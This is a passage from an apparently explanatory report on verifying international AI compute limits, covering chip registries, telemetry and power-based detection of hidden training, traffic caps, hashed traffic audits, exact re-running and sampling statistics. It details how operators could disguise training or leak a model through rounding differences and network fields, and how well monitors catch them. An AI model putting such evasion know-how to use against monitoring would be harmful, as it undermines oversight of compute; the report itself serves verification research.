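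Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking of new chips to keep working even if the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model falls, because inspectors follow each chip individually. Detection of hidden sites would fail first, because smaller sites have weaker signatures and there are more ordinary buildings of the same size. They do not think inspectors could rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

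These views conflict mainly over the chips that already exist when an agreement begins. MIRI expects the initial search to find a very large percentage of them. That may be right, but a search that found 99 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would still miss about 200,000. At 40 per cent of full speed, that many H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Many of the missing chips would be broken, idle or scattered among owners with no interest in training a large model, but any that a state had set aside before signing would be in working order.

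Hidden chips would also become more useful over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that improved methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train would take about 1,100 two years later. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the research behind these improvements, but Rahman assumes methods would still improve by 50 per cent a year, or more than sevenfold in five years. Some hidden chips would fail in the meantime, and their owner would have trouble replacing them.

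The argument that chip tracking makes large-scale evasion impractical is therefore strongest for private companies, which have to buy chips from someone and explain the spending. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against companies but only moderately effective against states. A government can pay from a secret budget, and it may control the officials responsible for counting the chips. Detecting evasion by a state would depend heavily on how well other governments knew its chip stocks before the agreement began. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments start tracking chips now, because every chip sold without a record adds to the number inspectors would later have to find.

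## Telling AI training from other computing

With a complete chip registry, inspectors would know where every chip was but not what it was doing. A data centre with 20,000 H100s could spend a month answering users' questions or training a new model. At 40 per cent of full speed, it could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training in that month, twice the European Union's threshold. The building, its power supply and its cooling would look the same in both cases.

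Inspectors therefore have to take measurements closer to the chips, which usually requires the owner's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a training cluster's most distinctive traffic stays on its internal network, where outsiders can't observe it.

### What training adds to inference

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict the next token, a chip runs the text forward through the model, using roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Inference consists only of this forward pass. In training, the chip also compares the prediction with the right answer and works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts this backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass. Training therefore takes about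 three times as much computation per token as inference. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 420 billion operations per token instead of 140 billion.

A training step ends with the optimiser update, in which the chip adjusts the parameters using the calculated changes, called gradients. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that this update contributes most to making training recognisable. The chip probably spends most of the update moving data in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly drops.

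In ordinary training, the copies of a model exchange these gradients after every step, while copies that only serve users have no reason to exchange anything. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients total about 1.34 terabytes. A group of chips that sends and receives that much every 10 seconds handles about 270 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips running inference might produce 10,000 tokens a second per chip, which at two bytes a token is only 1.4 megabytes a second for the group. By these rough estimates, the training traffic is nearly 200,000 times greater.

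Some kinds of inference still look a lot like training. A chip processing a long prompt handles many tokens at once, which keeps its arithmetic units about as busy as training does. Rahman and Tajdari compared how much arithmetic 286 set-ups performed for every byte they moved. None of the set-ups involved training, and most were inference, but 101 fell within the range for training. Inspectors who relied on this figure alone would raise false alarms on a large share of honest work, so they also need to know how a chip's activity changes over time.

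### Readings from the chips themselves

Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the amount of data moving in and out over the chip's link to the rest of the computer. Collecting these readings does not noticeably slow the chip and does not expose the model or its training data.

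The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H100. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, which can also keep a chip busy for hours. The researchers fitted a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to statistics from each 30-second stretch of readings.

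The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of the stretches correctly. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training stretches and mislabelled 3.06 per cent of the others as training. A "training" label therefore multiplies the odds of training by about 32, and a "not training" label divides them by about 88. That is strong evidence about one chip, but mislabelling 3 per cent of non-training stretches would produce a great many false alarms across a whole country's data centres.

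The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy stayed above 99 per cent whichever model they left out. When they fitted it to a single consumer chip, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 per cent. An inspectorate would therefore need examples from a good range of chips, but perhaps not from every model it monitors. All nine models came from Nvidia, however, so the results are little evidence of how the classifier would perform on chips from Google, AMD or Huawei. The test workloads also omitted services that answer many users at once, which account for much of the inference in real data centres.

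The study included 421 training runs that Rahman and Tajdari disguised, using 20 types of disguise. In the main test, they left out one type at a time, fitted the classifier to the others, and scored it on the type left out. The average detection rate was 92.2 per cent, and the rate was at least 99.6 per cent for the four types that used several chips together. Detection rates were lower for two types designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, averaging 43 and 87 per cent, and for one designed without that knowledge, at 59 per cent.

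These averages depend on which disguises the classifier has learned from. Without any examples of disguised training, it detected between 0 and 100 per cent of runs, depending on the disguise. Once it had learned from a particular type, it caught every run of that type. An operator with a lot at stake would look for a disguise the researchers had not tried, so it could evade detection much more often than the study's average. Repeated checks might not help much, because a disguise that evades the classifier once will probably evade it again.

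The results for several chips matter most, because no large model fits on one chip. But the largest test used eight chips in one machine, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect bigger runs to remain distinctive because they need so much communication between chips. That is plausible, but they could not check it in the study.

### When the operator controls the readings

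These detection rates assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings. A cloud company monitoring its customers can mostly rely on this assumption, because it controls the machines and the customers control only their own programs. A company or government that owns its chips could send inspectors invented readings, or readings recorded during earlier inference. The classifier might then label the data correctly without detecting what the chips were actually doing.

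To rule out tampering, Rahman and Tajdari call for hardware to protect the readings inside the chip, digital signatures to protect them on the way to the inspector, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the tamper-resistant hardware and verified monitoring firmware needed for this do not yet exist.

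*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that don't require trusting the chip or the computer it sits in. In one, an inspector sends the chip a calculation and times the reply. A chip that is busy with something else takes longer, and on an Nvidia T4 the delay grew with the size of the language model running alongside. In another test, the inspector fills part of the chip's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, requests a calculation that uses the data. If the operator has moved the data to free up memory, the reply arrives late.

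Monfared and colleagues rely on much less trust than Rahman and Tajdari do, but their measurements address the easier question of whether a chip is busy. A slow reply shows that it is, but serving users can keep a chip as busy as training does. The measurements could help to check a claim that chips are idle. Monfared and colleagues describe them as heuristic indicators, not proofs, and some of the calculations use a lot of power.

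Inspectors could instead measure power use with their own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after leaving that disguise out of its examples. It detected at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three disguises and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule based on the dip in power during the optimiser update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

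It is less clear whether such a classifier works outside the laboratory that built it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used new recordings from an H200 to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One flagged every sample of prompt reading as training. The other flagged very little of it but completely missed one hidden training run. These results are much worse than Rahman and Tajdari's on unfamiliar chips, possibly because Kimpson's workloads and recording equipment both differed from Gargiulo and Kulp's.

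In Kimpson's own method, the inspector records the chip doing each kind of work the operator has declared, and the monitor raises an alarm at anything that looks different. It therefore needs no examples of training. In the tests it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of disguised training samples. When Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among declared inference, the monitor found all of them, typically within three seconds.

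The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It raised none during declared inference, but that test lasted only about half an hour, which is too short to rule out an average of six false alarms an hour. The test also used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, whereas a real service might run many models with thousands of times as many.

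An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip is doing something the operator did not declare. When Kimpson ran ordinary non-AI work that had not been declared, the monitor was in alarm almost continuously. An incomplete reference recording is therefore a nuisance, but inspectors will notice it. A corrupted recording is more dangerous. If the chip was training while inspectors recorded what they thought was inference, the monitor may later fail to flag training. Inspectors would need to control the recording and occasionally run known training to check that the alarm still goes off.

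### What a power meter can show

Every computing operation uses energy, and training uses about three times as much per token as inference. Rahman and Tajdari argue that, for the same number of tokens, an operator can move the energy use around or do less training, but cannot make the two activities use the same amount of energy.

Training a model uses three times as much energy per token as serving it, but an operator can offset this by processing fewer tokens. The energy needed to serve 300 billion tokens would also train the same model on 100 billion, so an inspector who knows only the total energy cannot tell which happened. The threefold difference becomes useful if the inspector has a separate count of the tokens the site served, for example from its traffic with users.

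Even then, the energy cost of a calculation is not fixed. It depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage. Kimpson and colleagues work out how much hidden computation this uncertainty leaves room for, supposing that the declared work really ran and that the meter is perfect. In words, their energy limit is:

largest hidden computation = (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

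Overhead covers cooling and the power that idle equipment draws. In a hypothetical example, the declared work could have used 100 to 140 megawatt-hours and the overhead 20 to 30. A reading of 170 is then consistent with a site that did only the declared work, but also with one that used 100 for the declared work, 20 for overhead and 50 for hidden work. In the second case, if the hidden work used as little energy per operation as the declared work, the site did 50% more computation than it declared.

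For Nvidia A100 chips, they found that in the worst case, measuring total energy use could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because chips run some number formats faster than others. This is a cautious upper limit that an operator might not be able to reach, but they also found a way to schedule work that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 when inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions and the operator accepted several other restrictions.

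Even 5.9 per cent of a large site is a lot of computing. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s, it would leave room for up to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, which exceeds both MIRI's proposed ceiling and the European Union's threshold. Waiting longer does not help, because the uncertainty grows along with the declared work. The plutonium plant with a biased scale had the same problem.

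The timing of a site's power use may distinguish training from other computing better than the total does. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange gradients together, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows the training rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. Within five minutes, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. It needs only a meter on the site's supply that takes at least two readings a second.

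They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one defeated the method. The strongest version of this disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small-scale experiments, training an equally good model with the disguise took roughly two to four times as much computation.

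All of these power recordings were simulated. The model of training power was adapted from an existing one, but the model for inference had to be built from scratch, so real services could be easier or harder to distinguish. Any other equipment with a regular cycle of about a second would also set off the alarm. The power swings are large enough to worry grid operators, so a data centre could have an honest reason to install equipment that smooths them out before they reach the meter.

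Koopmanschap and Barten's doubts about identifying a 10-megawatt site from its electricity use concern the size of the load. If the simulated results hold at real sites, a fast meter on the supply could show whether a site is training AI or doing other computing, which an electricity bill does not show.

### Limiting traffic between machines

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical, so that inspectors have less to detect. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections within a group of chips but only a slow connection from the group to anything else. In their example, a group has 128 chips, and its outside connection could carry the text for inference but not the gradients for training.

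The chips in a group could still train a model by themselves. A group of 128 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would need about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 62 years to reach 10^26. Groups of that size might suit an agreement aimed at the largest models, but enforcing MIRI's ceiling would require smaller groups or another way for inspectors to check them.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a working prototype in July 2026. They connected two machines, each with two A100 chips, and measured the traffic between them. In their basic comparison, training averaged about 1 gigabyte a second and inference about 10 kilobytes a second, a ratio of about 100,000 to 1. Some other training runs reached 2 to 3 gigabytes a second.

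One proposal would cap data transfer at 1 megabyte a second, which is slower than many home internet connections. Text services stayed far below that cap, but image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second with only one request every two seconds. A busier image service would presumably exceed the cap, so the limit would have to be set according to the type of service.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested low-communication training, in which the machines exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitor easily flagged. They call this a naive attempt to get around the limit and warn that better methods might one day keep training below the limit.

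A cap that physically slows the traffic is harder to get around than an alarm, and it affects large models much more than small ones. At two bytes per parameter and 1 megabyte a second, sending one full set of changes would take about four and a half hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and more than two weeks for one the size of DeepSeek-R1. Compression would reduce both times, so the cap should probably become stricter as compression improves.

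The cap would slow honest operators when they load a model onto the chips. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and would need about 39 hours to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, limiting total traffic over a longer period, or having a trusted server check each model before passing it on. Loading sends data in one direction, while training sends it both ways, which should help inspectors tell the two apart.

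The prototype is much simpler than a real data centre. Its models fitted on one or two chips, whereas companies often spread a large model over dozens of chips in several machines. Those chips exchange a lot of data even during inference, so the cap would have to apply at the boundary of the whole group. The prototype also measured traffic with software on the operator's own machines, a method the paper calls "trivially spoofable". A hardware limiter would be harder to spoof, but inspectors would still have to check that no other cable or network connected the groups.

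### Reinforcement learning

The main objection to these methods is that AI companies now do a lot of training that consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning extensively to make R1. While the model is generating answers, the chips are running inference, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would label the work as inference.

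How much of the computation goes into writing answers depends on how many of them the developer uses. If learning from a token takes three times as much computation as generating it, and the developer generates k tokens for every token used in a training step, then

share spent on generation = k ÷ (k + 3)

Generation takes 25 per cent of the computation if the developer trains on every token generated, and 77 per cent if it trains on one in ten. Generation probably takes a larger share of the chips' time than of the computation, because a chip that produces tokens one after another spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

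Monitors on individual chips can more easily identify reinforcement learning as training, because it still includes backward passes and optimiser updates. If a quarter of the chips at a site do the learning and the rest only generate answers, inspectors who check ten chips at random have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one that is learning. But finding some training does not show how much the site is doing. If the rules allow small adjustments to existing models, inspectors also have to work out whether the answers from the other chips were used in the training.

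The effect of a limit on training computation depends on whether it counts the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. If only the learning steps count, a developer could use several times as much computation for reinforcement learning as the limit suggests. If generation counts too, inspectors have to distinguish answers generated for training from answers generated for users, even though the chips do the same work for both.

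The objection is stronger against a limit on traffic. With fewer chips doing the learning, more of the gradient exchange might fit inside one permitted group. The chips that generate answers still need regular copies of the improved model, but each copy looks like an ordinary model load. A legitimate service probably changes its model much less often, so frequent loading could be a useful indicator. Inspectors could also compare the amount of inference with the number of tokens that leave the site. This would produce some false alarms, because companies also generate a lot of text for internal testing and software development.

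None of the experiments described here included reinforcement learning among the workloads they tested.

| Study | What it measured | Largest set-up | Training it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 8 chips in one machine | Training and fine-tuning, up to 70 billion parameters |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to the chip | 1 chip | Fine-tuning, 4 to 21 billion parameters |
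| Kimpson | Current to the chip | 1 chip | Fine-tuning, 168 million parameters |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power to the whole site | Simulation only | Synchronised training |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Traffic between machines | 4 chips in two machines | Fine-tuning, up to 8 billion parameters |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller amount of data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left reinforcement learning for later work and say that a traffic limit may not stop it. They say the limit may not stop methods that adjust only a small share of a model's parameters either, because these methods exchange smaller gradients.

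The evidence is therefore most relevant to pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. A developer still has to pre-train any model it builds from scratch. A state that already has a good model, perhaps one that anyone can download, could skip this stage and use its hidden computing power for reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on pre-training in 2024 but expected that agreements might later have to cover inference and later training stages.

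Researchers could test much of this without waiting for a treaty. They could run reinforcement learning on a few machines with the existing monitors attached, then compare the readings with those from a busy inference service. That would at least show whether the monitors can still detect the learning steps when most of the surrounding work is inference.

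## Checking what a declared data centre says it ran

Power meters and traffic limits can at best separate training from inference, and cannot show which model a data centre was running or what the model was for. An inspectorate could instead require the operator to declare every job its chips run, and then test the declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides this test into checking whether the declared work happened as described and checking whether the chips did anything else.

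Cankaya (2026) describes a procedure for checking what a data centre says it ran in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft in which he asks readers to find faults. Devices on the cables entering and leaving the data centre compute a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of all the traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the traffic. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover supplies the matching data to a sealed room inside the data centre. Computers there repeat the work and compare the result with what crossed the cable.

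### How a hash commits the prover

A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256-bit hashes, of which there are about 10^77. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the input. Amodo, an engineering firm that is developing such devices, adds in *Network Traffic Hashing* that a secure hash function makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash.

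Suppose a prover runs a forbidden model in March and gives the verifier only a hash of the traffic. If the verifier asks to see that traffic in June, the prover has no practical way to find an innocent conversation with the same hash, so it must produce the real data or admit that it can't.

Hashing keeps the data secret only if the verifier cannot guess them. Chat services often send users one token at a time, and a typical model has about 200,000 possible tokens. If each hash covered a single token and nothing else unpredictable, the verifier could hash all 200,000 and see which one matched. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try 5 × 10^20 hashes in a month. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a sentence, that is enough to try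 every plausible run of six tokens. To prevent this, they recommend sending at least ten tokens together, or computing one hash over about 100 network packets.

When each hash covers a larger group of packets, the prover has to track what each hash contains. In the paper's example, a hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the model gives two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the prover needs both prompts to answer a challenge about it. Larger groups leave fewer hashes to store, but each challenge requires repeating more work.

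Storing the traffic looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would generate 1,260 petabytes a year. They put the cost of the hard drives at about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. The real volume could be far smaller, because they allow a generous 200 bytes per token, but the estimate leaves out backups and the servers that hold the drives.

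### What an audit can find

The prover gives the audit room the traffic behind the chosen hashes, a manifest describing what each stretch of traffic was, and the technical details needed to repeat the work. The computers first hash the traffic again. If any traffic is missing or has the wrong hash, the prover fails the challenge outright.

If the hash matches but the repeated calculation gives a different output, the prover may have lied about the model or recorded a setting wrongly, or the equipment may be faulty. If everything matches, the computers can then check whether the rules were followed, for example whether the model is on an approved list.

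Cankaya and colleagues aim to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the building. The devices on the cables do not stop the work itself. A prover could train a secret model on declared chips, but sending the finished model through a monitored cable would produce hashes that no declared job explains. Somebody could still carry it out on a disk, so the scheme also needs guards, cameras and searches. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) warns that the devices work only if they intercept all or almost all communication, and hardware can also leak signals by radio or through power lines.

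Ordinary traffic can also carry hidden messages. An outside computer that connects to a data centre chooses a port number, which tells the network where to send the reply. By choosing between two port numbers, the computer can signal one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The proposed device overwrites such fields with random numbers. To keep either side from choosing these numbers, each commits to a secret number before both reveal theirs, and the device combines the two.

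### Repeating a calculation exactly

Re-running is not straightforward because computers round as they go, so the order of additions can change the result. To four significant figures, 1,000 + 0.4 is 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. An AI chip splits long sums among many units, and the order in which it combines their results depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together.

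The differences are small. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in software that converts text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size shifted the numbers by at most about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic. Repeated runs were identical. In a language model, even a tiny shift can occasionally change which token comes out, and the text after that token then differs too.

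If a verifier accepted small mismatches, a prover could hide messages in them. Drawing on an earlier study, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these messages could carry about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in answers to customers in under three days. This worst case assumes that the chips are fully busy and the prover controls every answer, but the leak is by far the largest that the researchers could not close.

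Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the verifier need not accept any mismatch. Repeated inference runs on Nvidia chips gave results identical to the last bit when the chip model, the model's parameters, the software, the batch size and the division of the model among chips stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one whole number per step. Results differed only for some compressed models whose software added partial results in whatever order they arrived.

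Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. For one of the two main building blocks of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, it matched every number from four types of Nvidia chip. For the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million numbers recorded while the model processed a 4,000-token text. A verifier might therefore be able to check the work without owning the same chips as the prover.

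The program covers only inference on Nvidia chips. It handles models that use all their parameters for every token, whereas most frontier models use only some. Training is harder to check because parts of its software often add numbers in an unpredictable order. A commenter on the system overview objected that exactly repeatable training would require freezing every component of the software or endlessly rechecking it. The commenter also argued that each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so a verifier couldn't test a sample without a lot of computation. This second objection seems overstated, since a verifier could start from a saved copy of the model and repeat a short stretch of training. Freezing or rechecking the software would be a real burden, although AI developers already have reasons to want repeatable training, such as making faults easier to trace.

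### How many samples are enough

The verifier can repeat only a tiny part of the work. If a share f of the declared records is false, a randomly chosen record is true with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all true with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of picking at least one false record is therefore

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 random samples have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, chance of including at least one of them. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 samples work as well for a billion records as for a million. But if only 0.1 per cent of the records are false, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the verifier needs about 3,000 samples to reach 95 per cent.

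This calculation assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it picks. If it recognises only a share r of them, f × r takes the place of f. With 1 per cent of records false, the results are:

| False records recognised | Detection with 300 samples | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 300 |
| 50% | 78% | 600 |
| 10% | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 3% | 30,000 |

Checking more samples can make up for a test that often misses false records, but only if the misses are random. If the prover has found a kind of false record that always passes, checking more samples won't catch it.

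Honest records can also fail, perhaps because a stray particle flipped a bit during the original run. If 0.1 per cent of honest records fail, an audit of 300 has a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch at an honest site. If honest records never failed, the same audit would have the same chance of catching a prover who falsified 0.1 per cent of its records. To look for violations that small, the verifier needs honest failures to be much rarer than one in a thousand, which is a strong reason to want exact re-running.

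An audit needs only modest computing power. Cankaya considers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, served by a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Three server processors could repeat them in a day. A heavier audit, with ten times as many requests and longer texts, would need about 275. Imitating the chips' rounding raises both figures at least tenfold, to roughly 30 and 2,750 processors. Cankaya elsewhere gives a range of "tens to hundreds", which looks optimistic for the heavier audit, but even 2,750 is small compared with 100,000 AI chips.

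### The balance of computing

Sampling tests only what the prover declared, and a secret job may have no record to sample. The verifier therefore also needs a balance of computing, which compares the work the chips could have done with the work the prover has accounted for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic formula, in a proposal for auditing cloud companies:

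computing = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. If 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second run at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, they perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the prover can account for 95 per cent of this, the unexplained 5 per cent is about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

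The table shows how large a share of a site's computing would be enough to reach a given ceiling.

| Site and period | Computing at 40% utilisation | Share that equals 10^24 FLOP | Share that equals 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips, 90 days | 3.1 × 10^24 | 32% | Beyond the site's output |
| 10,000 chips, 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.2% | Beyond the site's output |
| 10,000 chips, one year | 1.3 × 10^26 | 0.8% | 79% |
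| 100,000 chips, 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.3% | 32% |

Rough accounts would be enough to enforce a ceiling of 10^26 at all of these sites, but a ceiling of 10^24 would require a large site's accounts to be accurate to a fraction of a per cent.

That precision is hard to reach because nobody knows utilisation exactly. If the prover reports 38 per cent when the true figure was 40, the difference is 5 per cent of the total, the same 1.6 × 10^24. Falsely reporting the chips as idle for four and a half of the 90 days would hide the same amount. The export proposal would check a company's usage logs against its bills, which would catch clerical mistakes, but agreement between the two is weak evidence if the company controls both.

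A chip at 40 per cent utilisation also has spare capacity, although much of it is hard to use because the chip is waiting for data. Kimpson tested a disguise in which training ran as a second process beside declared inference, using the leftover capacity. If such a process ran at 2 per cent of peak speed across the 10,000 chips, it too would perform 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Kimpson's monitor detected this disguise when its reference recordings were sound.

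Exact re-running may help narrow the gap. Batch size affects rounding, so if a prover claims to have processed 8 requests together but processed 16, some of them secret, the last digits of the output may differ from those in the re-run. In Cankaya's own tests, however, changing the batch size no longer changed the result when a model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek has also published software that gives the same output for every batch size, which makes an audit simpler but removes this clue to hidden requests.

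The verifier could also extend the memory test of Monfared and colleagues to all of a machine's memory. This would erase any secret model stored there, though the prover could restore it from another accessible copy. The system overview estimates that filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes and filling the drives hours. The machines could do little else during that time.

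Checking declared work by sampling is probably easier than showing that there was no undeclared work. If the prover falsely declares 10^24 of the site's 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier chooses samples in proportion to the computing they used, 92 samples have a 95 per cent chance of including a false one. Scher and Thiergart say that showing there was no undeclared work is non-trivial for most methods. Even the most restrictive power-meter arrangement in the previous section left 5.9 per cent of capacity uncertain, and ruling out 10^24 undeclared FLOP at this site would require less than 3.2 per cent.

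### Protecting secrets without trusting the other side's chips

Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". The prover will not want a rival's equipment to handle its models and its customers' messages unless it is sure that nothing will leak, and the verifier will not accept results from computers that the prover could have rigged.

A chip that both sides trust would be hard to make, because someone at the factory could tamper with it in ways that are almost impossible to detect. According to the system overview, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

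In the overview's design, both sides therefore have to trust only simple optical parts. A fibre splitter, made by fusing strands of glass, sends a copy of the signal to each side. When the verifier's device sends out a hash, the prover receives a copy, computes the hash from its own record of the traffic and confirms that the device sent nothing else. The prover also retransmits the signal with its own equipment to remove any message hidden in the timing or the light. The verifier then checks another copy to make sure the prover has not altered the hash.

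The audit room would hold at least three computers from different suppliers, including one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. All of them would receive the same data, and a result would leave the room only if they agreed. A rigged computer could still leak one bit each time by deliberately giving a different result, so the prover and verifier would set a limit on such faults in advance. If the re-run needed fast AI chips that nobody trusts, a small trusted computer would give them the inputs but withhold the prover's claimed output, so that a rigged chip could not copy it.

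*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes attaching a secure processor to AI chips to issue "receipts" for the data they process. The receipts would give more direct evidence of what the chips did, but the verifier would have to trust the processor.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the audit room unnecessary. They use cryptography to let a prover show it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. The overview cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, three chips could prove about 300 such passes a day. A model 100 times as large would need roughly ten times as many chips, if the trend in smaller models continues. However, current methods use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet combined them with the exact rounding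 of an AI chip.

### What exists and what is still a design

Most of the individual parts exist in some form, but nobody has tested them together against a determined opponent.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and hashing traffic | Commercial devices that copy traffic, which stock exchanges already use | The complete device that neither side has to trust |
| Removing hidden messages | A research device that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits a second | A version with fixed circuits that is harder to attack |
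| Exact re-running | Cankaya's program for one small model | Training, and chips from other makers |
| Audit room | Simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | A working room for AI |

Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of their device in software, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A single data-centre link typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. The researchers expect dedicated hardware to keep up, which is plausible because comparable devices already do. But they say the complete design still needs testing. *Fides*, an open-source project, offers another software version for inference.

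Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a progress review by Amodo. According to the review, the basic algorithms had advanced considerably, but the security of the re-run servers, the secure installation of the devices on the cables, and physical security were "not on track". Attempts to break the re-running system had not begun.

The cost and time figures come largely from the people proposing the system. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to use cheap parts and cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. For the full system, Cankaya gives goals rather than estimates. It should cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent, and take weeks or months to install. Months may be realistic for attaching devices to cables, but probably not for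 persuading two rival states that the whole system is secure, since the most adversarial tests have yet to start.

Checking training would also take much more equipment than checking inference. For inference, the monitored cables could surround a group of a few hundred chips, since most of what crosses them is prompts and answers. A large training run exchanges gradients across thousands of chips, so the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or monitor its very fast internal links. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, leaves open whether those links would still work after a splitter diverts some of their light or would need amplifiers, and suggests starting with a demonstration on inference alone. Cankaya expects the verifier to rely on testing the finished models until it can check training directly.

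## Deciding when an alarm justifies action

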